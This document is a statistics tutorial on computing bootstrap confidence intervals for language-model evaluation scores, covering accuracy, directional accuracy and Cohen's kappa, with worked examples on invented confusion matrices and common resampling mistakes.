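# Bootstrap confidence intervals for language-model evaluation scores

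## What an evaluation score estimates and what a confidence interval promises

A language model's evaluation score depends partly on which test cases happened to be included, and a confidence interval is a range around the score that shows how large this effect of chance is. The bootstrap is one way to compute that range. The evaluator draws cases at random, with replacement, from the test set, recomputes the score on the drawn cases, repeats this thousands of times, and looks at how much the recomputed scores vary. The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the method in 1979. It is appealing largely because it needs no formula specific to the score, so the same few lines of code work for a simple percentage and for statistics whose uncertainty is hard to derive by hand.

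Many published scores still come without a range. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, informally searched the psychology literature for peer-reviewed articles that used large language models and reported performance figures. Fewer than half gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty.

### The score and the quantity behind it

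In an invented example, a model answers 60 items (test questions or cases) and gets 44 right. Each item has a pair of labels: the ground truth, which the evaluator takes as correct, and the prediction, which is the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs whose two labels match, here 44/60 = 0.733. Other metrics use the same 60 pairs, such as directional accuracy, which merges finer labels before comparing them, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement.

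The 73% score describes those 60 answers exactly, barring errors in the ground truth. But people who run an evaluation usually want to know how often the model would be right on all items of that kind, including those not in the test. That wider success rate is the target quantity, and 73% is an estimate of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the questions are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. Anglin's target quantity is the value that an infinite sample of pairs would give.

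The two readings of a score call for different intervals. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions. In NIST's comparison of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The bootstrap resamples questions, so its intervals are for generalized accuracy.

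The assumption that the test items are a random sample is often doubtful. Usually someone wrote them or collected whatever was easy to collect, so it is hard to say what population they represent. A confidence interval accounts for the chance involved in sampling items from that population, but not for a test set that is easier, cleaner or older than the cases the model will be used on.

### How much a score moves from sample to sample

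Suppose the model's true success rate were 75%. Fresh sets of 60 items would then give 45 right answers on average, but one set might give 41 and the next 48. This is sampling variation. We usually measure it with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repeated samples of the same size.

For a proportion the standard error has a short formula. Score each item 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the true success rate. A single such result has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

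SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, the evaluator uses the observed score in its place. For 44 of 60, this gives a standard error of √(0.733 × 0.267 / 60) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, which is about 3.4 items out of 60. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items, 240 here. In Miller's example, a fictional model scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

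The simplest 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With enough items, the central limit theorem makes the score's sampling distribution close to normal, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For the 60 items, the interval is 0.733 ± 0.112, or roughly 62% to 85%. That range includes both an accuracy of two in three and an accuracy of five in six, so 60 items leave considerable uncertainty about how accurate the model is.

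The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Sixty questions about six passages of text would carry less information than sixty independent questions.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in "62% to 85%, with 95% confidence" describes the procedure that produced the interval. If someone repeatedly drew new samples of 60 items and computed an interval by the same method each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the target quantity. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives this definition, following the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and distinguishes the confidence procedure, which is random, from the interval it yields on one occasion, which is a fixed pair of numbers. The method does not justify saying that the target quantity has a 95% probability of lying between 62% and 85%.

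The 95% frequency does not apply to the single computed interval from 62% to 85%. The target quantity is a fixed number that either lies in that interval or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* therefore puts the chance that it does at either 100% or 0%. It also notes that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the interval is correct, a condition evaluators tend to forget.

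A 95% credible interval, from Bayesian statistics, does have a 95% probability of containing the target, but computing one requires a prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible success rate was before the model answered anything. A confidence interval needs no prior, but its guarantee is less direct.

Most people surveyed misinterpret what a confidence interval guarantees. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 empirical studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In the best-known study of confidence intervals, Hoekstra and colleagues showed 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about an interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's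 methods, so the 2% figure may understate how many people understand intervals, but later surveys in Spain and China also found that most respondents accepted false statements.

When a study is repeated, the new result falls inside the old 95% interval about 83% of the time, according to a simulated figure cited by Lytsy and colleagues. Many researchers expect about 95%, and this misreading matters more in practice than the previous one. The old interval is centred on the old score, which has its own error, and the new score has error too. A team that reruns an evaluation on 60 fresh items and gets a score outside its earlier interval has therefore not shown that the model changed. On the 83% figure, this happens about one time in six even when the model is the same.

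### Coverage

The guarantee concerns a procedure, so we can test the procedure by measuring its coverage, the proportion of repeated samples in which its interval contains the target quantity. A 95% interval method should have coverage near 0.95. If coverage is 0.85, the intervals are too short or in the wrong place, and they should not be called 95% intervals. Coverage above 0.95 is a milder fault, because the intervals contain the target at least as often as they should but are wider than necessary.

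Researchers cannot check coverage on a real evaluation because the target quantity is unknown, but they can estimate it by simulation. They fix a true success rate, say 0.80, randomly generate 60 right-or-wrong results at that rate, compute the interval and note whether it contains 0.80. After several thousand rounds, the share of intervals that contained 0.80 is the estimated coverage. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, give the standard error of this estimate as the proportion formula again, with coverage in place of p and the number of rounds in place of n. At a coverage of 0.95, the standard error is 0.007 after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 after 10,000, so a gap between 0.95 and 0.94 could easily be due to chance in a small simulation. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies in one medical statistics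 journal, and 93 did not mention this kind of error.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran such a test for language-model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). At 100 items, the "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, short of the intended 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the basic bootstrap interval also falls short for right-or-wrong scores, with coverage of about 80% at 30 items and 91% at 100.

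These figures are averages over many true accuracies, so a method that does well in the middle of the range can look good overall even if it does badly at the ends. Anglin fixes the true rate at one value at a time, from 0.5 to 0.95, which shows where a method does badly.

More items normally bring coverage closer to 0.95, but Morris and colleagues explain that when the score is biased, coverage gets worse as the sample grows. If the target quantity is 0.73 but the test set over-represents easy items, the score might tend towards 0.78. With 60 items, the interval would then contain 0.73 about 85% of the time, by the normal approximation. With 600 items this falls to about 16%, and with 6,000 to practically 0%, because the interval narrows around 0.78. A narrow interval from a large benchmark is therefore no evidence that the benchmark measures the intended quantity.

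### The idea of the bootstrap

The direct way to learn how much a score varies would be to collect many new sets of 60 items and score the model on each, but evaluators rarely have the items or the budget. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed using the observed data in place of the population. The evaluator gives each of the 60 pairs a weight of 1/60 and draws new sets of 60 from them with replacement, so one pair may appear three times and another not at all. The scores of these new sets, called resamples, vary around the observed score roughly as observed scores vary around the true score.

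Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, traces the bootstrap to the plug-in principle, which statisticians already used, of substituting an estimate for something unknown. The standard error above applied this principle by substituting 0.733 for p. The bootstrap substitutes an estimate of the whole distribution instead of a single number.

Efron's paper compared the bootstrap with the jackknife, an older technique that recomputes a statistic n times, leaving out one observation each time. He showed that in large samples the bootstrap correctly estimates the variance of a sample median and the jackknife does not. He also used the bootstrap to estimate the error rates of a classification rule. His simplest example was a variable that is always 0 or 1, like the score on each question when the metric is accuracy. The bootstrap variance of the mean can then be calculated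 by hand as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed proportion. For 44 correct answers out of 60, the bootstrap standard error is therefore 0.057, the same as the standard formula for a proportion gives.

Miller notes that evaluators commonly bootstrap the standard error of a mean score, and considers this unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. He is right for plain accuracy on independent items, because resampling only reproduces, with some random noise, a number that a simple formula gives exactly. The bootstrap is useful for metrics that are not simple averages, such as kappa.

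The bootstrap does not create new data, though Hesterberg reports that some people distrust it because it seems to. Drawing more resamples makes the computed interval more stable, so that two runs of the same code agree more closely, but it does not change the centre, spread or shape of the bootstrap distribution, which the 60 pairs determine. Drawing larger resamples does not help either. Sets of 240 drawn from the 60 pairs show roughly how precise a bigger test would be, but an interval computed from them would overstate the precision of the 60-pair test.

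Resampling does not bring the estimate nearer to the truth either. Suppose the model's true success rate is 0.80, but the 60 sampled items happened to be harder than usual for it. A score of 44 or lower would come up by chance about one time in eight. Every resample is drawn from those same 60 scored items, so the resampled scores centre on 0.733 however many resamples we draw. An interval of roughly 62% to 85% still includes 0.80, so it allows for this sampling error. It cannot allow for kinds of items that are missing from the sample. If the model always fails on one type of item, and that type makes up 1% of the wider set, a test of 60 items will more likely than not contain none of them, and then no resample will contain one either.

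## Computing accuracy, directional accuracy and Cohen's kappa

The invented score of 44 out of 60 depends on how the evaluator groups the labels. Each item is a question about how some quantity changed, answered with one of five ordered labels from strong decrease to strong increase. The confusion matrix below counts the 60 items by true label (rows) and predicted label (columns).

| Ground truth | Strong decrease | Decrease | No change | Increase | Strong increase | Total |
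|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong decrease | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Decrease | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| No change | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Increase | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Strong increase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 4 | 12 | 11 | 24 | 9 | 60 |

The predicted and true labels match in the diagonal cells, which contain 2 + 6 + 4 + 12 + 5 = 29 pairs, so exact accuracy is 29/60 = 0.483. Of the 31 errors, 26 are off by one step and five by two.

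### Merging labels into directions

An evaluator who cares only about the direction of change can merge the two decreases into "down" and the two increases into "up".

| Ground truth | Down | No change | Up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 13 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| No change | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Up | 1 | 4 | 27 | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 33 | 60 |

Now 13 + 4 + 27 = 44 pairs match, and collapsed directional accuracy is 44/60 = 0.733. In the 15 extra matches, the model got the direction right but the strength wrong. The merged score doesn't measure strength, which this model judges poorly, labeling only 7 of the 18 strong changes correctly. Replacing every "strong" answer with its plain counterpart would reduce exact matches only from 29 to 28 and leave the directional score unchanged.

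Definitions of directional accuracy differ in which kinds of error they count. Of the 16 errors left in the merged table, the model predicted a change when nothing changed in six, answered "no change" when something changed in seven, and got the direction backwards in three.

| Items scored | Right | Score | Always answering "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 44 of 60 | 0.733 | 0.533 |
| Items whose ground truth is a change | 40 of 50 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
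| Items where ground truth and prediction are both changes | 40 of 43 | 0.930 | 0.640 |

All three scores are computed from the same 60 answers. The directional accuracy of 0.930 counts only the three reversals as errors, and a model can raise it by answering "no change" whenever it is unsure, because those items then drop out of the denominator. Directional accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. The last column matters too. Of the 50 true changes, 32 are increases, so a model that always answers "increase" gets 64% of them right.

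The score also depends on which labels are merged. Merging everything except "up" into one label gives 49 of 60, or 0.817. Merging mild changes with no change, while keeping the strong changes separate, gives 43 of 60, or 0.717. Each of these merges could be defended, but an evaluator who tries several and keeps the best inflates the score, and a confidence interval computed afterwards doesn't account for that. Evaluators need to fix the mapping before anyone sees the results, preferably for a reason unrelated to them. For example, in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) compared a model's relevance labels for search results with those of human assessors. They merged "relevant" with "highly relevant" because the assessors had used only two levels for the older search topics.

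When strength matters, it can be scored separately, because a high directional score can hide errors in strength. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) tested two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini, on papers about genetic variants. The models classified the experimental evidence as pointing to a damaging effect or to none, and graded its strength on a four-level scale. Expert curators had already labelled both. The models scored 0.926 and 0.963 on direction but only 0.359 and 0.338 on strength, and they got both right in 0.335 and 0.321 of cases. Saadat and Fellay attribute the gap to the way experts grade strength, which depends on how well the laboratory test was validated. Papers often report that only in figures or supplements.

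### Cohen's kappa, step by step

A score of 0.733 looks less impressive when always predicting "up" scores 0.533. Cohen's kappa includes a similar comparison in the metric itself. *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960) introduced kappa to measure agreement between two people labelling the same cases. In model evaluation, the model and the ground truth take the place of the two people.

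The calculation starts by asking how many matches would occur if the model used each label as often as it did but handed the labels out without looking at the items. In the merged table the ground truth is "down" for 18 items and the model answered "down" 16 times. Shuffling the model's answers at random over the items would put a "down" on a true "down" 18 × 16/60 = 4.8 times on average. The same calculation gives 10 × 11/60 = 1.8 matches for "no change" and 32 × 33/60 = 17.6 for "up". Together that is 24.2 matches out of 60. As a proportion, with the rounding left to the end,

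p_e = (18 × 16 + 10 × 11 + 32 × 33) / 60² = 1454/3600 = 0.404

Perfect agreement would be 60 matches, which leaves 35.8 to be gained beyond chance. The model's 44 matches are 19.8 above chance, and kappa is the ratio of the two. With p_o for the observed accuracy,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.733 − 0.404) / (1 − 0.404) = 0.553

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. A model that always answers "up" gets a kappa of 0, because its accuracy and its chance agreement are both 32/60. On the five original labels, chance agreement is 866/3600 = 0.241 and kappa is 0.320.

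Some papers use the name "Cohen's kappa" for a different statistic. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models could recover the confidence level (low, medium, high or very high) that climate scientists had attached to a statement. They report Cohen's kappa but set chance agreement at 25%, the success rate of a uniform guess among four labels. Their best model without web search had an accuracy of 48.7%, and (48.7 − 25)/75 gives the 31.6% they report. The two calculations agree when the ground truth contains every label equally often, but otherwise they can differ. On the invented data, setting chance agreement by a uniform guess gives a kappa of 0.600 for three labels and 0.354 for five, while Cohen's calculation gives 0.553 and 0.320. Both are valid statistics, but a reader cannot compare kappas from different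 papers without knowing which calculation each paper used.

### Partial credit for near misses

Plain kappa treats all errors alike, so calling a strong increase an "increase" counts as much as calling it a "strong decrease". In *Weighted kappa*, Cohen (1968) let the evaluator weight each kind of disagreement separately. The usual weight for ordered labels is the square of the number of steps between truth and prediction, so a one-step error has weight 1, a two-step error 4 and a four-step error 16.

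On the five-label table the model's 26 one-step errors and 5 two-step errors cost 26 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 46. The same weights applied to the shuffled answers give an expected cost of 177.3. Quadratic-weighted kappa is the share of that cost the model avoids:

κ_w = 1 − 46/177.3 = 0.741

Linear weights, which penalize a two-step error by 2, give a kappa of 0.554. The weights treat all steps as equally large and add no penalty for crossing zero. Predicting "increase" for a true decrease therefore gets the same penalty as predicting "no change" for a strong increase, which may not reflect the harm to someone who will act on the sign of the prediction.

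The kappa function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, measures the steps between labels by their positions in a list, which it sorts alphabetically unless the user supplies the list. This puts "decrease" next to "increase", and quadratic-weighted kappa for these 60 pairs comes out at 0.25 instead of 0.74. Coding the labels as the numbers 1 to 5 avoids this problem.

The same 60 answers therefore have a kappa of 0.32, 0.55 or 0.74, depending on merging and weights. Many papers describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's scale, which runs from "slight" through "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) to "almost perfect". On that scale, the three values count as fair, moderate and substantial agreement. Because the label depends on the merging and weights, the evaluator should choose both in advance, as with the mapping.

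### Kappa and label frequency

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. For example, the model is 90% accurate on each of two invented tests, which both have 100 items and two labels, A and B.

| Ground truth | Balanced: predicted A | Balanced: predicted B | Skewed: predicted A | Skewed: predicted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 88 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 5 | 2 |

With balanced labels, chance agreement is 0.50, so an accuracy of 0.90 gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the skewed test, 93 of the 100 true labels and 93 of the 100 predictions are A, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.870. The same accuracy then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.870)/(1 − 0.870) = 0.23.

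Critics call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, trace the debate through decades of medical statistics. The paradox now appears regularly in work with language models. On some subsets in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators mostly agreed but had a kappa of 0.000 because one of them had used only the dominant label. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its validation of human labels for this reason; on one set the annotators had agreed on 49 of 50 items. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of models used as judges, calls the difference between accuracy and kappa "kappa deflation". This difference is 0.10 in the balanced test above and 0.67 in the skewed one.

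The skewed table also differs from the balanced one in the model's accuracy on each label. In the balanced test, the model is right on 90% of the items with either label. In the skewed test, it is right on 88 of the 93 A items but only 2 of the 7 B items. If it had kept its 90% accuracy on both labels, a 93 to 7 split would give a kappa of about 0.51. Label frequency alone explains the fall in kappa from 0.80 to 0.51, and the further fall to 0.23 occurs because the model misses most items with the rare label.

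Kappa can vary greatly with label frequency even when agreement stays the same. In *Annotation Agreement in the LLM Era*, a university lecture, Zhao (2026) tabulates kappa at a constant 82% agreement. It is 0.640 when half the items are positive, 0.390 when 10% are and 0.066 when 1% are. These values assume a labeller who is right 82% of the time on both positives and negatives. Kappas from test sets with different label mixes are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

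### Alternatives to kappa, and the replies

Two alternatives to Cohen's kappa are common. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets chance agreement at a uniform guess, which for two labels makes it 2p_o − 1. This is accuracy on a different scale, and it is what Lacombe and colleagues calculated under Cohen's name. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of one label's share in the truth and its share in the predictions. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains Gwet's reasoning that raters flip a coin on some items and are certain on the others, and that a lopsided set of labels is a sign of little coin-flipping. As labels become more skewed, AC1's chance term shrinks towards 0 while Cohen's grows towards 1. For more than two labels, AC1's chance term is the sum of π(1 − π)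 over the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one.

| Data | Accuracy | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skewed test | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Skewed test, always answering A | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| The 60 items, three labels | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The third row is the best argument for kappa. A model that never reads the question gets an AC1 of 0.92, higher than the AC1 of a model that finds at least two of the seven B items. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme case, in which two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time and disagree as often as those frequencies allow, on 20% of cases. Their AC1 is 0.76 and their kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 measures something different from kappa and that nobody should use Landis and Koch's terms to describe it. They also think earlier critics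 exaggerated kappa's problems, since 80% agreement is decent when labels are balanced but is the lowest possible when both raters say "positive" 90% of the time.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in all cases. In their main example, three raters classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. Zec and colleagues consider the kappa plainly misleading, but the raters' label counts suggest otherwise. The raters used "community" 4, 0 and 6 times, and if the 84% is the share of trials on which all three agreed, only one trial got that label from more than one rater. They usually agreed on the common label, "individual", but hardly ever on which trials to label "community", which is roughly what a kappa near zero means.

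*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence against kappa, from an experiment in which the right answers were known. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest, and the researchers used their answers to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, varying the difficulty, the number of labels and the skew. Percentage agreement predicted true reliability best (r² of 0.84), followed by AC1 (0.72). Kappa had an r² of 0.31 and underestimated true reliability by about 31 percentage points on average. With labels split 99 to 1, kappa averaged 0.04 while true reliability averaged 0.56.

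How far this carries over depends on what "true reliability" means. Zhao and colleagues define it as agreement minus the part that comes from lucky guessing, so two raters who correctly call 99 ordinary items ordinary are reliable even if they can't spot the exception. A defender of kappa would say that the point was to spot the exception. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* compares many agreement indices over hundreds of thousands of tables and also favours alternatives to kappa. But its reference index equals PABAK when there are two labels, so kappa was bound to look bad wherever labels are skewed.

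For a model scored against ground truth, the choice between accuracy and kappa depends mostly on what the evaluator wants to know. Accuracy estimates how many answers will be right on similar items, and by that measure always answering A really is better than the model in the skewed test. Kappa is a better measure of whether the model can tell the labels apart. Saadat and Fellay's published figures imply that about 90% of the decided papers had the label "damaging", so gpt-4o-mini's accuracy of 0.926 was barely better than that of always answering "damaging". The same figures imply a kappa of 0.48 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.79 for o4-mini, a far larger gap than the four points between their accuracies. This reflects a real difference in performance, since gpt-4o-mini recognised 37% of the "not damaging" cases and o4-mini recognised 83%.

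*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) reports the same pattern when models tagged programmers' comments. Most tags do not apply to most comments, so "does not apply" is usually right. Accuracy was over 75%, but the chance-corrected score was about half that.

Delgado and Tibau raise a different objection, which applies even when every model is scored against the same ground truth. They compare kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for two labels is the ordinary correlation between truth and prediction coded as 0 and 1. The two metrics can rank classifiers in opposite orders, especially when nearly all the errors are of one kind, and in those cases they prefer the MCC. But they also prove that kappa and the MCC are identical when the confusion matrix is symmetric, so switching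 metrics wouldn't change the score on the skewed test, which has five errors each way and an MCC of 0.23.

It is sensible to report the confusion matrix, accuracy, kappa and the score of the best constant answer together. When PABAK and kappa are close, label frequency is not distorting kappa much. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) used this check on a model that classified child welfare records by the drugs they mentioned, and the two statistics tracked each other closely. Label frequency can also distort weighted kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), weighted kappa was high (0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights) when two annotators' counts were spread across the scale, but it varied widely and could turn negative when one rating made up the great majority. Gwet's AC2, a weighted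 version of AC1, is meant for that situation.

### Answers that match no label

All 60 invented answers are valid labels. In practice, a model sometimes returns an empty string, a refusal or two labels, and the evaluator needs a rule for these cases before the run starts. The safest default is to count them as wrong and keep them in the denominator, since they would not give a user a usable answer.

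Suppose the test had 64 items: the 60 above plus four whose correct label was "up" but for which the model's output matched no label. Dropping the four leaves accuracy at 0.733 and kappa at 0.553. Counting them as wrong lowers accuracy to 44/64 = 0.688. To compute kappa in that case, the evaluator adds a fourth column for unusable answers, which is never the correct label, and kappa falls to 0.490. Weighted kappa also needs a distance between "up" and an unusable answer such as an empty string. There is no natural value for it, so the evaluator must choose one, for instance the largest distance on the scale.

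Dropping a few unparseable answers has little effect on accuracy. Thomas and colleagues dropped 90 results out of 96,000, which could not have moved accuracy by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Exclusions matter more when models fail at different rates. Saadat and Fellay allowed the answer "not clear", excluded those cases from accuracy, and separately reported the share of cases each model decided (they call this coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval). That share was 0.994 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.916 for o4-mini. If "not clear" counts as wrong, gpt-4o-mini scores 0.920 and o4-mini 0.882, and the ranking reverses. Unlike a garbled answer, "not clear" is legitimate, and for a clinical geneticist it may be much better than a wrong answer. An evaluator who permits it should publish the share of items decided next to the accuracy on them.

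## Building a percentile interval by resampling pairs

For accuracy, directional accuracy or kappa on the 60 invented pairs, the steps are:

1. Compute the metric on the 60 original pairs. This is the score to report.
2. Number the items 1 to 60 and draw 60 of these numbers at random, with replacement.
3. Take the ground truth and the prediction of every drawn item together. An item drawn three times contributes its pair three times.
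4. Compute the whole metric again on these 60 pairs and store the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 10,000.
6. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored results as the two ends of the interval.

In pseudocode:

```
score = metric(truth, prediction)
repeat 10,000 times:
    idx = 60 random integers from 1 to 60, with replacement
    store metric(truth[idx], prediction[idx])
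low, high = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values
report score, low, high
```

*SnappyMeal* (2025), a study of an AI food-logging app, also defines a resample as the pairs selected by one random draw of indices. It writes the resample as a set, but code has to use a list because a set keeps only one copy of a repeated item. A resample of 60 items leaves out about 22 of the original items on average and repeats others in their place. Without the repeats, each resample would have about 38 items, and the interval for accuracy would be about a quarter too narrow.

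Step 4 matters most for kappa, because the label frequencies change from one resample to the next and chance agreement changes with them. Suppose one resample has 46 matches, with 17 "down", 10 "no change" and 33 "up" in the ground truth and 14, 12 and 34 in the predictions. Chance agreement is then 0.411 and kappa is 0.604. If chance agreement were held at the original 0.404, kappa would be 0.609. Over many resamples, holding chance agreement fixed overstates kappa's standard error by about 6% on these data.

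The score to report is the one from step 1, not the average of the stored values. For accuracy, the two differ only by random noise. For kappa, the resampled values average about 0.549, slightly below the observed 0.553, because kappa tends to be a little low in small samples. The observed kappa already has this bias, and Hesterberg points out that the bootstrap average would have it twice.

An evaluator who has only a published confusion matrix can run the same procedure. Drawing 60 pairs with replacement is equivalent to drawing the nine cell counts of the merged table from a multinomial distribution with 60 trials, where each cell's probability is its share of the 60 items. Drawing nine counts is also faster than drawing 60 indices.

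### Keeping truth and prediction together

The worst mistake in this procedure is to resample the truths and the predictions separately. If the code draws a different list of indices for each, the truth for item 7 may be paired with the prediction for item 41. Labels paired this way match only as often as expected by chance, so expected three-way agreement falls from 0.733 to 0.404 and kappa falls to about 0. On the invented data, the resulting "95% interval" for directional accuracy runs from 17/60 to 32/60 (0.283 to 0.533), and the observed score lies far outside it.

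This calculation instead estimates the range of scores for a model that uses each label as often as this one but whose choices are unrelated to the items. Such a model would reach 44 matches less than once in a million tests. Hesterberg uses a related method, the permutation test, to see how often chance would produce a correlation as high as the 0.86 observed between short programme and free skate scores in women's figure skating at the 2014 Olympics. He shuffled one column of scores and left the other alone. He adds that shuffling both columns in the same order would leave the correlation unchanged, because every skater would keep her own two scores.

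Separate redrawing can go unnoticed when labels are skewed, because the interval may still contain the score. On the skewed test above, with 100 items, 90% accuracy and chance agreement of 0.870, separate redrawing gives an interval of about 0.80 to 0.93, which contains 0.90. The correct percentile interval is 0.84 to 0.95.

The `bootstrap` function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, resamples each array independently by default, which makes it easy to break the pairs by mistake. An evaluator who passes in the truths and predictions as two arrays must set `paired=True`. For plain accuracy, it is simpler to pass in a single array of ones and zeros for right and wrong answers. The function also defaults to the BCa interval, a corrected version of the percentile interval, so anyone who wants the plain percentile interval has to request it.

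### Merging labels and filtering items

The evaluator can merge the five labels into three directions before or after resampling. With the same random draws, all 10,000 stored scores are identical either way, because merging changes each pair's labels independently of the other pairs and resampling only decides which pairs appear. This holds only if the mapping is fixed, because a rule such as "merge any label with fewer than five items" could produce a different mapping in each resample, and the interval would then describe a mixture of metrics.

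When a score covers only some of the items, the evaluator should resample before filtering. Directional accuracy, for example, was 40 out of 50 on the items whose ground truth is a change. To get its interval, the evaluator should draw from all 60 pairs, discard the drawn pairs whose truth is "no change", and divide the number of correct predictions by the number of pairs left. That denominator usually falls between 44 and 55, just as it would vary if someone collected 60 new items. The same applies to the score of 40 out of 43 on items where truth and prediction are both changes. Its denominator also depends on how often the model answers "no change".

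Hesterberg, however, recommends holding some observed facts fixed during resampling, such as the sizes of two groups under comparison, even if they could have come out differently. Following that advice, the evaluator would resample only the 50 changes, drawing 50 each time. The standard error is 0.0566 with this method and 0.0567 when drawing from all 60, so the choice hardly matters here. Drawing from all 60 lets every metric in a report use the same resamples.

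That approach can fail on small subsets. If only five of the 60 items belonged to the subset, about 54 of 10,000 resamples would contain none of them, and the score would be zero divided by zero. The Python library NumPy then returns "not a number" for both ends of the interval. Discarding the empty resamples avoids this, but many of the remaining resamples would contain only one or two relevant items. Five items are too few for a useful interval in any case.

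### Plain accuracy is a binomial count

For plain accuracy, an evaluator can calculate the bootstrap distribution exactly, without drawing any resamples. Each draw independently picks one of the 44 correctly answered items with probability 44/60, so the number of correct answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 60 trials and success probability 44/60. There are about 5 × 10^106 possible ordered resamples but only 61 possible counts, and the binomial formula gives each count's probability.

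| Right answers in a resample | Probability |
|---|---|
| 36 or fewer | 0.0169 |
| 37 or fewer | 0.0321 |
| 50 or more | 0.0494 |
| 51 or more | 0.0241 |

The 2.5th percentile is 37, the count at which the cumulative probability first reaches 0.025. The probability of exceeding 50 is 0.0241, just under 0.025, so the 97.5th percentile is 50. The percentile interval for directional accuracy is [37/60, 50/60], or 0.617 to 0.833. The "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" formula gave 0.62 to 0.85.

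The upper end of the interval can change with the random seed, the starting value that determines a computer's random draws. With 10,000 resamples, the share with 51 or more right answers varies a little around 0.0241. For a little over a quarter of seeds, it exceeds 0.025, and the upper end jumps from 50/60 (0.833) to 51/60 (0.850). Two people with the same data and code could therefore report different upper ends. There is no possible value in between because scores on 60 items move in steps of 1/60. Raising the number of resamples to 100,000 reduces the chance of a jump to about 3%, and the binomial calculation removes it.

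Even without that noise, the interval can be poor when there are few items or the score is near 0 or 1, because the binomial distribution here uses the observed 0.733 in place of the true success rate.

### The argument over formulas and resampling

Miller would use the bootstrap only in complicated cases. He argues that, with many questions, the central limit theorem applies to any score with a finite variance, so a formula works for partial credit as well as right-or-wrong scoring.

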